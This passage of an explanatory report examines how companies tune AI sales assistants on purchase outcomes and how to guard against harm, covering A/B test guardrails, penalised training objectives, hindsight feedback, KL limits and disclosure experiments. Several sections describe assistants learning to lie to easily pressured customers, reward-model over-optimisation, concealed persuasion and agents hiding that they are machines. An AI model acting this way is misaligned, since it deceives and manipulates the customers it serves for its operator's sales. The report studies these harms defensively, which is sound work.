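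This method saves reading time but does not add evidence. Slingshot would still need 131,000 messages from each arm to detect a doubling, though it could check them all at a reasonable cost.

A company also has to correct the count for the detector's mistakes. If a detector flags a share *t* of bad replies and a share *f* of good ones, the true rate of bad replies is

(share flagged − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

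Suppose *f* is 0.1%. Among 131,000 messages, the detector would raise about 131 false alarms, compared with at most 24 correct ones under the incumbent. A doubling of violations would increase total alarms by only about 15%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate correction that combines a few human labels with many automatic ones and can estimate error rates separately for different types of conversation. For rare and serious violations, the simplest solution is for a person to read every flagged message, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many violations the detector misses.

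### Harm to a small group

An average can also hide harm that is common within a small group. Suppose a new prompt persuades customers who find it hard to say no. They make up 2% of buyers, and their return rate rises from 4% to 20%, while the other 98% still return 4%. The overall rate becomes

0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 20% = 4.32%.

This is within a margin of half a point, so the prompt would pass even a very large test. The Javo trial's margin for complaints has a similar weakness. It applies to all visitors, but only 8% of them used the chat. If chat users normally complain as often as anyone else, their complaint rate could quadruple without exceeding the margin.

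Tests for stopping an experiment early can also miss harm to a minority of participants. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, simulated an experiment with 2,000 participants in which a new treatment harmed some people and had no effect on the rest. When the treatment harmed 10% of participants, a standard stopping test ended the experiment less than 20% of the time, even if the harm was severe.

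The remedy is to check groups separately. If the shop knew which buyers belonged to the 2%, it could detect a rise from 4% to 20% with about 61 of them per arm, or roughly 3,000 buyers per arm in total. That is far fewer than it needs to rule out a half-point rise overall. But the shop does not know which group to check, and checking 20 groups at the usual threshold produces one false alarm on average. A stricter threshold that allows for 20 checks nearly doubles the number of buyers needed.

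Adam and colleagues developed CLASH, a method for cases where nobody knows the affected group in advance. It uses other participants' results to estimate how likely the new version is to harm a person with given characteristics. The stopping test then gives more weight to people the version probably harms.

An evaluation of CLASH used data from a technology company's experiment with a software update on 500,000 people. The update made the product much worse in one of eight regions, slightly worse in three and better in two. With checks after every 20,000 participants, CLASH would have stopped the experiment at 40,000, while an ordinary stopping test would have stopped it at 60,000.

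CLASH would probably work poorly for a group as small as 2%. In the simulations, the harmed minority usually made up at least an eighth of the participants, and the method may fail when only a few members of the minority have taken part. CLASH also needs recorded characteristics that are related to the harm. The shop should use only characteristics it knew before the assistant's first reply, such as the device, the country or the customer's opening message. If it compared customers who refused an offer twice, the groups in the two arms might differ because the prompts affect how often people refuse.

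Privacy limits this kind of check. Javo did not ask for or infer a visitor's age, health or financial difficulties, which protects people from an assistant that might exploit this information. But the company therefore cannot easily tell whether harm falls mostly on elderly or indebted customers. One compromise is to ask a random sample of buyers about these things in a later survey, and to keep the answers away from the assistant and its training data.

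When a metric warns of harm to one group, Adam and colleagues suggest weighing the severity of the harm against the benefit to others. If an app starts slowly on some phones, the company might end the test only for those phones. But if an assistant pushes some customers into debt, the company should end the test for everyone, particularly as it may not be able to identify all those at risk.

### Small allowances that add up

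The limits in the previous examples apply to each test separately, so small increases can add up when a company tunes its assistant repeatedly. If each new prompt may raise the return rate by half a percentage point over the current one, eight prompts in a row could raise it from 4% to 8% even though each passed its test.

Four points is the worst case. In a test with an 80% chance of approving a harmless prompt, a prompt that uses up the whole allowance passes only about 2.5% of the time. But a prompt that raises returns by 0.2 points passes about 39% of the time, and eight such prompts would add 1.6 points. Spotify's additional check for any clear worsening would stop some of these prompts, but only in tests large enough to detect such small changes.

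Medical researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies it for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. The paper simulates several rules for approving updates, using two measures of accuracy with a margin of five percentage points on each.

In one simulation, each update worsened one measure by half the margin and improved the other by a quarter of the margin, alternating between the two. After two updates, both measures had fallen by a quarter of the margin. When each update only had to be acceptable compared with the latest approved version, the software ended up significantly worse on both measures.

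Comparing every update with the original version would prevent that decline, but this rule performed worst in another simulation, where the updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Once the software was much better than the original, even a bad update looked acceptable by comparison. Comparing with the latest version led to the highest average accuracy in this simulation. Feng and colleagues recommend rules that compare an update with every version approved so far. These rules kept the decline under control in both simulations, though they can be slower to approve real improvements.

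The furniture shop could follow this advice by keeping two baselines. A new prompt's return rate would have to be no more than half a point above the current prompt's, and no more than half a point above the lowest rate of any prompt so far. The total allowed increase would then stay at half a point for as long as the programme runs.

Return rates also vary with the season and the products, so a fair comparison with the original prompt requires a holdout. For harms that are visible in transcripts, the shop can instead run each new prompt and the original on the same fixed set of past questions and compare the answers. This exposes no customers to an old prompt and can reveal a gradual change even if no single revision made much difference.

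### Review after release

After a prompt launches, all visitors get it instead of half, so evidence about it accumulates twice as fast. Harms too rare to count during the test may become visible within a few months. The company therefore has to keep reading conversations after launch, and to decide in advance what would make it restore the previous prompt.

Reading a modest number of chats can set a useful upper limit on how often a violation occurs. If staff read 300 randomly chosen chats and find no case of a particular violation, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1% of chats. After 3,600 clean chats, the limit falls below 0.1%. These figures hold only while the prompt stays the same, so a shop that changes its prompt every month has to restart the count every month. Targeted reading should supplement the random sample because it finds more problems, but it can't show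 how common they are without a correction.

Akpinar and colleagues recommend tracking risky replies across whole conversations. Suppose 1% of an app's replies encourage the user to depend on it. With the same average rate, those replies could be spread thinly over all conversations, so that most users see one occasionally, or concentrated in a few, so that some users see dozens. If they are concentrated, the company should read those conversations first.

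Without a comparison group, a rise in violations can be hard to interpret. A shop that sees more invented discounts in late November may have a worse prompt, or it may have more customers asking about Black Friday deals. To find out which, the shop can run a sample of the new customers' opening messages through the previous prompt as well. If invented discounts are equally common with both prompts, the customers have changed. This works best for the first reply, because customers' later messages respond to what the assistant has already written.

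Monthly reading is too slow for some harms. During its A/B tests, Slingshot monitors safety in real time and automatically restores the previous prompt if Ash follows its crisis procedures less reliably or other problems become more frequent. The same mechanism would be useful after a launch, if the old version is still ready to run.

Human reviewers also need the power to stop a launch even when the metrics look good, as the GPT-4o update showed. The furniture shop could give that power to whoever reads its chats. That person's pay should not depend on sales, and the plan should state which findings are enough to block a prompt, so that nobody has to argue about it when results are good.

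## Changing the training objective to protect users

A guardrail can only reject a harmful version after someone has built and tested it. A company that trains its assistant can also put the harm into the training objective, the score that training tries to raise, so that the model learns to avoid the harm in the first place. One way is to set a limit:

maximise *S* subject to *H* ≤ *L*.

Here *S* is the average sales score per conversation, *H* is the share of conversations with a false claim, and *L* is the highest share the company will accept. The other way is to subtract a penalty:

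maximise *S* − *w* × *H*.

The weight *w* is the number of sales the company would give up to prevent one false claim. If there are several harms, each has its own limit or weight.

### What a false claim costs

Suppose the furniture shop scores each sale as 1 and trains its assistant with a penalty for falsely claiming that only two sofas are left. Software catches 80% of these claims. The claim raises a typical customer's chance of buying from 8% to 10%, an undecided customer's from 20% to 35%, and an easily pressured customer's from 8% to 40%. The table shows how much making the claim changes the assistant's expected score.

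| Customer | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | +0.01 | −0.14 | −0.78 |
| Undecided | +0.14 | −0.01 | −0.65 |
| Easily pressured | +0.31 | +0.16 | −0.48 |

If the penalty for lying has a weight of 0.01, the assistant learns to lie to everyone. A weight of 0.2 makes the penalty for each detected lie equal to a fifth of the sale's value, or $120 on a $600 sofa. That is enough to protect most customers, but the assistant still gains by lying to those who are easiest to pressure. The average rate of false claims would drop sharply, but the remaining ones would be made to the people they harm most.

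A very large weight causes a different problem, because the detection software also flags some true statements. If it wrongly flags 1% of accurate stock warnings and the weight is 10, each accurate warning lowers the reward by 0.1 on average through the penalty. A warning that raises a typical customer's chance of buying by only 0.02 therefore reduces the reward overall, and the assistant learns not to mention stock at all. The penalty also doesn't discourage a kind of lie that the software never catches, however large the weight is.

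If the company sets a limit, it doesn't have to choose the penalty weight. The training program can raise the weight while the model exceeds the limit and lower it when the model is well below. The two methods are closely related. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) explains that, for computing time, a fixed penalty weight acts like a fixed limit. But a limit of 1% false claims lets the model use them wherever they increase the reward most. If 2% of customers are easily pressured, the assistant could lie to half of them and stay within the limit.

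*Learning to Sell* (2026) uses a stricter rule for a simulated selling agent. Any violation ends the episode with a score of −1, while an episode without violations scores between 0 and 1, however many deals the agent closes. If the software always detects a violation, committing it can therefore never improve the agent's score. The rule works for invalid actions, which a program can recognise with certainty, but whether a sales pitch is misleading is often a matter of judgement.

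### Penalties in a real sales system

Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, has published a penalised objective. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a sales agent trained on simulated customers. At the end of each conversation, the agent earned points for a conversion and lost points for violations such as false promises and prohibited terms. The compliance score is 100 minus the violation points.

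| Model | Conversion | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| General model without sales training | 20.0% | 70.2 |
| Starting model, trained to imitate real sales conversations | 22.2% | 59.1 |
| Best of the rival training methods for compliance | 22.5% | 68.5 |
| New method | 24.4% | 66.7 |

The new method increased both sales and compliance compared with the starting model. The starting model had the lowest compliance of the four, perhaps because it had learned habits from human salespeople. The rival method was more compliant than the new one, so choosing between them means deciding how many more violations to accept for each additional sale. Yang and colleagues do not give the weights they used for conversions and violations.

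They also show that the weight assigned to a reward can differ from its actual influence on training. A large reward that varies a lot, such as a completed sale, can outweigh a smaller one. They address this by rescaling the rewards for individual replies separately from the rewards for whole conversations. This mainly protects qualities such as brevity and variety, because conversions and violations are still combined in one end-of-conversation score.

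The results come entirely from simulated customers. Across 50 combinations of product and customer type, simulated conversion correlated with real conversion at 0.97. The simulator can therefore predict which products are easy to sell, but the correlation does not establish that simulated customers react to a false promise as real people would. The evaluation also counts a lower "identity detection rate" as an improvement. This apparently means that the agent revealed itself as a machine less often, which many customers would consider a harm.

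### Feedback after the consequences

A penalty requires someone to list the harms beforehand. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, instead changed when the assistant receives its feedback. People who rate a shopping assistant right after the chat have to guess how well the purchase will turn out, so the assistant can earn a better rating by raising their expectations, whether or not the product meets them. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a model first simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rating comes afterwards.

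In the main experiment, a simulated customer chooses among three products, such as televisions. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and often prefers the cheapest product that meets it. Only the assistant can see the full list of features. The customer asks questions and then buys one of the products or leaves. True utility, the measure of how well this turned out, is:

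- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the product does not meet the requirement;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays $1,807 when a suitable television costs $1,475 therefore scores 0.82.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It compared conversations with two shops' assistants and chose which had given better service, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. Under immediate feedback, it chose as soon as the conversations ended. Under partial hindsight, it was first told whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

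The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, a small model, trained by reinforcement learning. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | +0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. In one example, a customer wanted a television that could play 3D films. A model trained on immediate feedback replied that all three televisions could, although the listing for the cheapest did not specify this, and the customer bought the cheapest. The model trained with hindsight pointed out that this information was missing and recommended the cheaper of the two suitable televisions.

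Hindsight made the advice much better, but +0.18 is still modest, since a customer who leaves without buying scores 0.

#### The test with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned them to assistants trained in one of the two ways. Each person had a shopping scenario with a set requirement, chose from ready-made questions, and read answers that the models had generated in advance. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

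| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the two assistants appeared only when people learned what they had bought, so a satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would not have detected it. The size of the effect in a real shop is uncertain because the 200 participants spent no money of their own and shared only ten scenarios.

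#### What the simulator has to know

The simulation can be imperfect as long as its mistakes do not depend on what the assistant told the customer, because the assistant then cannot improve its score by making misleading claims. The program that simulates the outcome should therefore not see the sales conversation. The small model's version fits this reasoning, since a less accurate simulator lost only part of the benefit.

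Errors that always favour the same products are more serious. In these experiments, the simulator could look up whether a television had 8K resolution, but no catalogue lists whether a sofa's cushions will sag after ten weeks. If every sofa stays comfortable in the simulation, an assistant that recommends one that sags will receive good ratings both before and after the simulated purchase. A furniture shop would have to build the simulation from its own records of returns and repairs, and from later customer surveys.

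Hindsight feedback also misses problems the customer never discovers. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. Because the product met the requirement, the simulated outcome gave the customer no reason to complain about paying $180 too much. Liang and colleagues also test a version that shows the rater all the options, which would expose this problem, but real customers rarely get that information. A shop that earns more on expensive products would need a separate check for this kind of steering.

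### Loan calls at ByteDance

An objective can have many parts without any representing the customer's interests. Li and colleagues trained a ByteDance sales assistant that phones Douyin app users and encourages them to take up offers. Adding its accuracy and naturalness scores together worsened both results and made training unstable.

Li and colleagues therefore handled the two goals separately. In each training step, the model is first trained to recall facts from a customer's record and calculate loan interest. It is then trained to write better replies, with a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy saved after the accuracy training.

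Other scores measure qualities such as naturalness, faithfulness to the conversation and coverage of what the customer asked. For each case, the software ranks these scores by how strongly each would currently change the model, then assigns weights that fall in equal steps down the ranking. Five scores would get weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. This keeps a single score from dominating, but the ranking doesn't reflect how much each score matters to the customer. If the company added a penalty for pressuring customers as another of these scores, it could get the lowest weight in a conversation where it was needed.

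In the 14-day live test, overall conversion was 16.5% higher with the assistant than with a scripted calling system. The campaign targeted 3.1 million users, and 40% of the calls connected. Among the users reached, the share who completed a transaction or other action in the app that day was 30.1% higher. The gain was 32.6% among users ByteDance had picked because their profiles suggested they were likely to buy, and 21.5% among those who had left the app partway through an operation.

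In a separate experiment, automated calls produced about 60% as many extra conversions as human calls did, and their total conversion rate was about 89% of the human callers' rate. Together, these figures imply that people who received no call converted at about 73% of the human callers' rate, so roughly four in five conversions in the automated group would have happened without a call.

Accuracy and coverage help the person called, who needs the right interest rate and answers to their questions. But none of the scores measured whether the person wanted the call, could afford the loan or was better off for taking it. The assistant's instructions were to guide customers to "complete the loan". The live results do not include repayment problems or complaints about the sales calls, although Li and colleagues warn that companies must balance conversion against transparent, user-centred information.

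Even the accuracy of one published example is doubtful. The customer had a credit limit of 1,000 yuan and an interest rate of 19.8%, and her interest-free coupon had expired the day before the call. A sample reply, apparently to the same customer, offers interest-free loans of up to 30,000 yuan. The reply illustrates the format and may not have come from the trained model, but a training objective for lending has to penalize this kind of error.

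To account for the borrower's interests, ByteDance could subtract points when the assistant continues after a refusal, and count a loan that goes unpaid after three months as a failure even though it was a conversion. Repayment results would come late, and penalizing unpaid loans could lead the company to avoid poorer customers, so that measure would need its own checks.

### What restraint cost Javo

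Training examples can also teach an assistant limits on its behavior. Javo's 34,000 constraint examples taught it not to invent discounts or product features, to admit to being an AI when asked, and to hand over to a human on request. They amount to about 2% of the 1.65 million examples that taught it to write sales messages. Tannenbaum compared Javo with versions that lacked parts of this training, using a sales benchmark with simulated customers and a policy test that measures the percentage of shop tasks a model completes while following the shop's rules.

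| Version | Sales benchmark (0–10) | Policy test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.73 | 65 |
| Imitation of sellers only | 6.51 | 70 |
| Full training without the constraint examples | 7.13 | 58 |
| Full training with them (Javo) | 7.01 | 73 |

Leaving out the constraint examples raised the sales score by 0.12 and lowered the policy score by 15 points. Full training without them improved the original model's sales score by 1.40, so including them reduced that gain by about 9%. They may not have reduced it at all, since the 95% interval for Javo's sales score (6.87 to 7.15) includes the score of the version trained without them.

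Training the assistant to imitate sellers raised its policy score from 65 to 70. The next stage rewarded messages that came before progress towards a sale. Without the constraint examples, the score then fell to 58, lower than before any sales training. If the imitation-only version also lacked those examples, as its description suggests, the fall came from training on outcomes. This is some of the most direct evidence that training an assistant to sell can make it less likely to follow rules, although it comes from one company's tests and Tannenbaum gives no margin of error for the policy scores.

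Restraint reduced sales little here, partly because the model could sell well without breaking these rules. It would reduce them more where the extra sales come from the harmful behaviour itself. In the earlier lamp example, pressure accounted for all ten of policy B's additional sales, so forbidding pressure would remove the whole gain. Because the test checks whether the assistant follows shop policy, an assistant can also pass without serving customers well, for example by correctly refusing a refund under an unfair policy.

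### Limiting how far training can move the model

Most of these training methods also limit how far the model can move from its starting version. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two versions give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. As with harm, a developer can cap the divergence or subtract a penalty for it. Yang and colleagues at Meituan, for example, used a penalty with a weight of 0.05.

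The limit is there because a reward model is most reliable for replies like those it learned from. As training moves the assistant further from those replies, the predicted reward keeps rising, while the true quality of the assistant's replies peaks and then falls. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) describe this pattern, known as over-optimisation, in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

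How much movement is safe depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

*σ* √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here *σ* is how much replies vary in quality, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and *p* is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given question. Picking the best of four drafts, as Chai did, corresponds to a divergence of 0.64 and a gain of at most 1.13*σ*. Allowing more divergence helps only until *K* reaches the second term. Beyond that, the data cannot support further improvement, and the model risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

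Because the second term is a logarithm, the benefit of more data grows slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles the divergence the data can support and raises the maximum gain by about 40%, if *p* is not too small. Aouad and colleagues tested this prediction by training small reward models on up to 300,000 choices made by a much larger reward model, which stood in for true human preferences. The best quality they could achieve grew about as slowly as predicted. A shop with a few thousand recorded purchases should therefore keep its assistant close to the starting model.

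#### Training in repeated rounds

A company that retrains its assistant every month must also choose which model to start from. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with simulated preferences, collecting new preferences on the latest model's replies in each round. Over-optimisation tended to shrink over the rounds, especially when the reward model was trained on data from all rounds so far, but it did not disappear. Restarting from the original model each round was the most robust choice, though it limited how much the assistant could improve. Models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

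Continuing from last month's model also weakens the limit on divergence. If the company measures divergence only from the latest version, the assistant can change a little every month and end up far from the original model. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that resetting the reference model during training can lead to models for which the reward is more accurate. A company that resets the reference should still compare the result with the original model.

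#### What a limit on movement cannot fix

Aouad and colleagues assume that the comparisons, though sometimes noisy, reflect what people truly prefer. Purchases, however, can misrepresent preferences in a consistent direction. If customers buy more when the assistant pressures them, more sales data will make the reward model favor pressure with greater statistical confidence, and Aouad and colleagues' formula would appear to justify changing the assistant further. Wang and colleagues object that limiting how much training changes the assistant can suppress useful improvements and hide the question of what the objective should be. They instead adjust the reward to allow for its possible errors, though the reward must still be roughly right. In their tests, this raised peak quality to 1.43, compared with 1.27 for a standard method and 0.79 for a more pessimistic way of allowing for errors.

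Keeping a model close to its starting version also preserves that version's faults. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it returned to a version that was probably already too sycophantic, and tightly limiting how far training could move the model from that version would have preserved that fault.

The limit usually applies to the average across conversations, so the assistant's behaviour can still change greatly in a few of them. Suppose an assistant starts out pressuring 1% of customers, and training raises this to 90% among the 2% who are easiest to pressure but changes nothing for the rest. The divergence is about 3.8 for the affected customers but only 0.08 on average, an eighth of the divergence from picking the best of four drafts. To prevent this, the company would have to limit the divergence in each conversation as well as the average, or penalise the pressure directly.

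## Disclosure, user awareness and legal limits

Penalties, guardrails and limits on training all depend on the company's decisions. Customers would need less of this protection if they knew the assistant's purpose and could weigh its advice accordingly. Recent experiments suggest that a simple label does little, and that a notice explaining what the assistant is designed to do helps only partly.

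### Persuasion in a bookshop

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others each chatted with one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

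In one chat version, the model described all books neutrally and sponsored ones appeared first. In the other three, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these added "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In another, the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
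|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Those who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page had little or no effect, while the persuasive chatbot tripled the rate.

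The models rarely made false statements. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and added caveats about the books they were not promoting. The more they did this, the more often participants chose a sponsored book, although some conversations may have encouraged both the promotion and the choice. The furniture shop's check for statements that contradict its catalogue would miss most of this behaviour.

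The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The true effect could be zero or a drop of as much as 12 points, which would still leave the share far above chance. The comparison is also slightly weaker than a normal randomised one, because the researchers tested the version without labels in January and the labelled version in February.

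Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, so a company that measured only sponsored sales would prefer the open version. It might choose concealment if it also counted how many customers noticed bias, because only 14.6% of participants reported bias when the model hid its aim, compared with 22.3% when it did not. With labels, the share must have been at least 35%. A guardrail based on complaints about bias could therefore penalise the version that was most honest with customers.

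People who notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can still be influenced by it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot steered people towards a particular book, and the effect remained clear among those who correctly guessed which book it favoured.

### Whether the persuaded readers were worse off

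After choosing a book, participants in the Salvi experiment could keep it or take $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again between the book and the money. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group exposed to persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. In the search group, it fell by 1.2 points, which may be due to chance.

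Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction, since people whom a chatbot had merely pushed into a choice would readily have taken the money. This is some evidence that persuasion did little harm here, and most people who had kept their book still wanted it once they knew the truth. It has several weaknesses as a measure of welfare:

- About two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so most had little attachment to their choice in any group.
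- With about 400 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 5 points.
- Participants had not read the book, so keeping it shows what they expected from it. A persuasive assistant can raise expectations, as the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate feedback did.
- The researchers picked the sponsored books at random from titles that matched the request. On average they were as suitable as the alternatives, whereas a real shop may promote products because they earn more.

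The second choice is also hard to interpret. Some people may have given up the book because they disliked being manipulated, even though they would have enjoyed it. The researchers could not deliver e-books and eventually paid participants the price of the book instead, but participants did not know this when they made either choice.

Salvi and colleagues instructed their models to persuade and did not train them on sales. Their experiment therefore shows how much a company could gain from this behaviour, but not that tuning on purchases leads to it. A few lines of instructions were enough, and the effect did not differ clearly between the five models. A program that rewrites prompts and keeps whichever versions sell more of a profitable product could find similar instructions.

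### A purchase metric can reward dishonesty

The most basic disclosure is that the assistant is a machine. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, an announcement by the study's publisher, INFORMS. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

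Suppose 10% of calls lead to a sale when the chatbot doesn't disclose that it is a machine. If disclosure caused a drop that large, about 140 customers per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A company that used A/B tests to decide whether to disclose would soon learn not to, long before it had enough data to detect a rise in misleading claims.

Luo and colleagues regard the lost sales as unfortunate and attribute them to a prejudice against machines, since customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, despite its competence. If so, some customers may have turned down an offer that suited them. But many people reasonably want to know who is selling them a financial product. Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing late reduced the loss. Tuning on sales would favour late disclosure too, because by then the conversation has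 already influenced the customer.

The company therefore has to decide on the disclosure separately and keep it out of the tests. At the furniture shop, the notice could be a fixed part of the chat window, identical in every test arm. Neither the system prompt nor the software that rewrites the prompt could then change it. Reviewers would also need to check that the assistant does not play down the notice to customers. In the Salvi experiment, some models treated the "Sponsored" label as a sign of quality.

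### Knowing what the assistant wants

An honest label probably reduces a chat assistant's effectiveness much less today. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side, and measured their support for the policy before and after on a 100-point scale.

| Notice | Average change in support |
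|---|---|
| None | +12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | +13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | +6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% said so afterwards, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. In sales calls in 2019, by contrast, a customer could easily mistake the caller for a human. Luo and colleagues had already found that customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly to the disclosure.

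The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal. This notice halved the effect. Participants who read it argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. The chatbot could not adapt to the notice because the researchers displayed it on the survey page and did not send the chatbot's server any record of who had seen it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied political opinions on issues where people had proved easy to persuade. The notice may also lose its effect when people see it every day. Still, the contrast with the bookshop labels is plausible, because a "Sponsored" label describes the book, while the chatbot's instructions explain why it is praising the book.

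A notice of this kind is harder to write for an assistant tuned on outcomes. The furniture shop's system prompt might only tell the assistant to help customers choose, so quoting it would not reveal the tuning. An accurate notice would have to describe how replies are selected, such as "We choose how this assistant replies partly by how much customers buy." Neither experiment tested such a notice. It might also make customers discount good advice, such as a true statement that the sofa fits through the door. Because the notice would probably reduce sales, the shop would have to exclude it from the tests too.

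### How often shoppers check

Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which removed a defence that real shoppers have. Surveys suggest many shoppers do check what AI tells them. Gartner (2026) found that 54% of people who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check all the information it gave them. In a separate survey, at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for cheap goods such as household supplies, though 31% would let it narrow their options.

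WKBW's *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* reports a survey by Product.ai, a shopping technology company, in which 86% verified AI recommendations elsewhere before buying. The same article cites an Accenture survey in which 74% would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. Accenture surveyed active AI users, which may explain part of the difference, and both companies have a commercial interest. RetailWire's *AI shopping* describes an Idea Grove survey in which 27% believed that brands may have gamed the algorithm to look better.

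Consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest, according to research reported in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). Rejecting suggestions protects consumers less than it seems to, because someone who buys one of five suggested sofas has rejected 80% of them, but the assistant still chose all five. Checking another website can reveal a wrong price or a false claim about the fabric, but it is less likely to reveal a better sofa that the assistant never mentioned.

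Checking also fails for some people. In a survey reported in *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026), some consumers regretted following AI advice, and most held AI companies at least partly responsible for the integrity of its sources.

### Which laws cover a tactic nobody intended

If an assistant learns to mislead customers without being instructed to, whether a law covers it depends mainly on whether that law is based on intentions or effects.

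| Rule | Main content | Covers an unintended tactic? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans harmful manipulation | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Users must know they are talking to an AI | Only if the tactic hides this |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Bans misleading and aggressive selling | Yes |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned, not yet law | Not yet |
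| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Bans unfair or deceptive practices | Yes |
| California's bot law | Bans hiding a bot's identity to deceive buyers | Probably not |

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission interprets "purposefully" broadly in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, so the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation or deception. For example, a system may learn to manipulate because its training data contain many examples of manipulation, or to deceive because deception improves its performance. The Commission calls its guidelines non-binding in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited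 artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

An exception covers incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Records of guardrails and audits could therefore matter in court. A company whose tests had repeatedly selected the same manipulative tactic would find it harder to argue that the tactic was incidental.

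The requirement of significant harm excludes most bad purchases. The Commission considers how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but each person's harm must be significant. If ten thousand customers each overpaid by $20, the harm would probably not qualify, and neither would the harm to someone who bought a sofa they could return. The harm might qualify if an assistant pushed people into loans they could not repay. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and users' preferences as an example of lawful persuasion.

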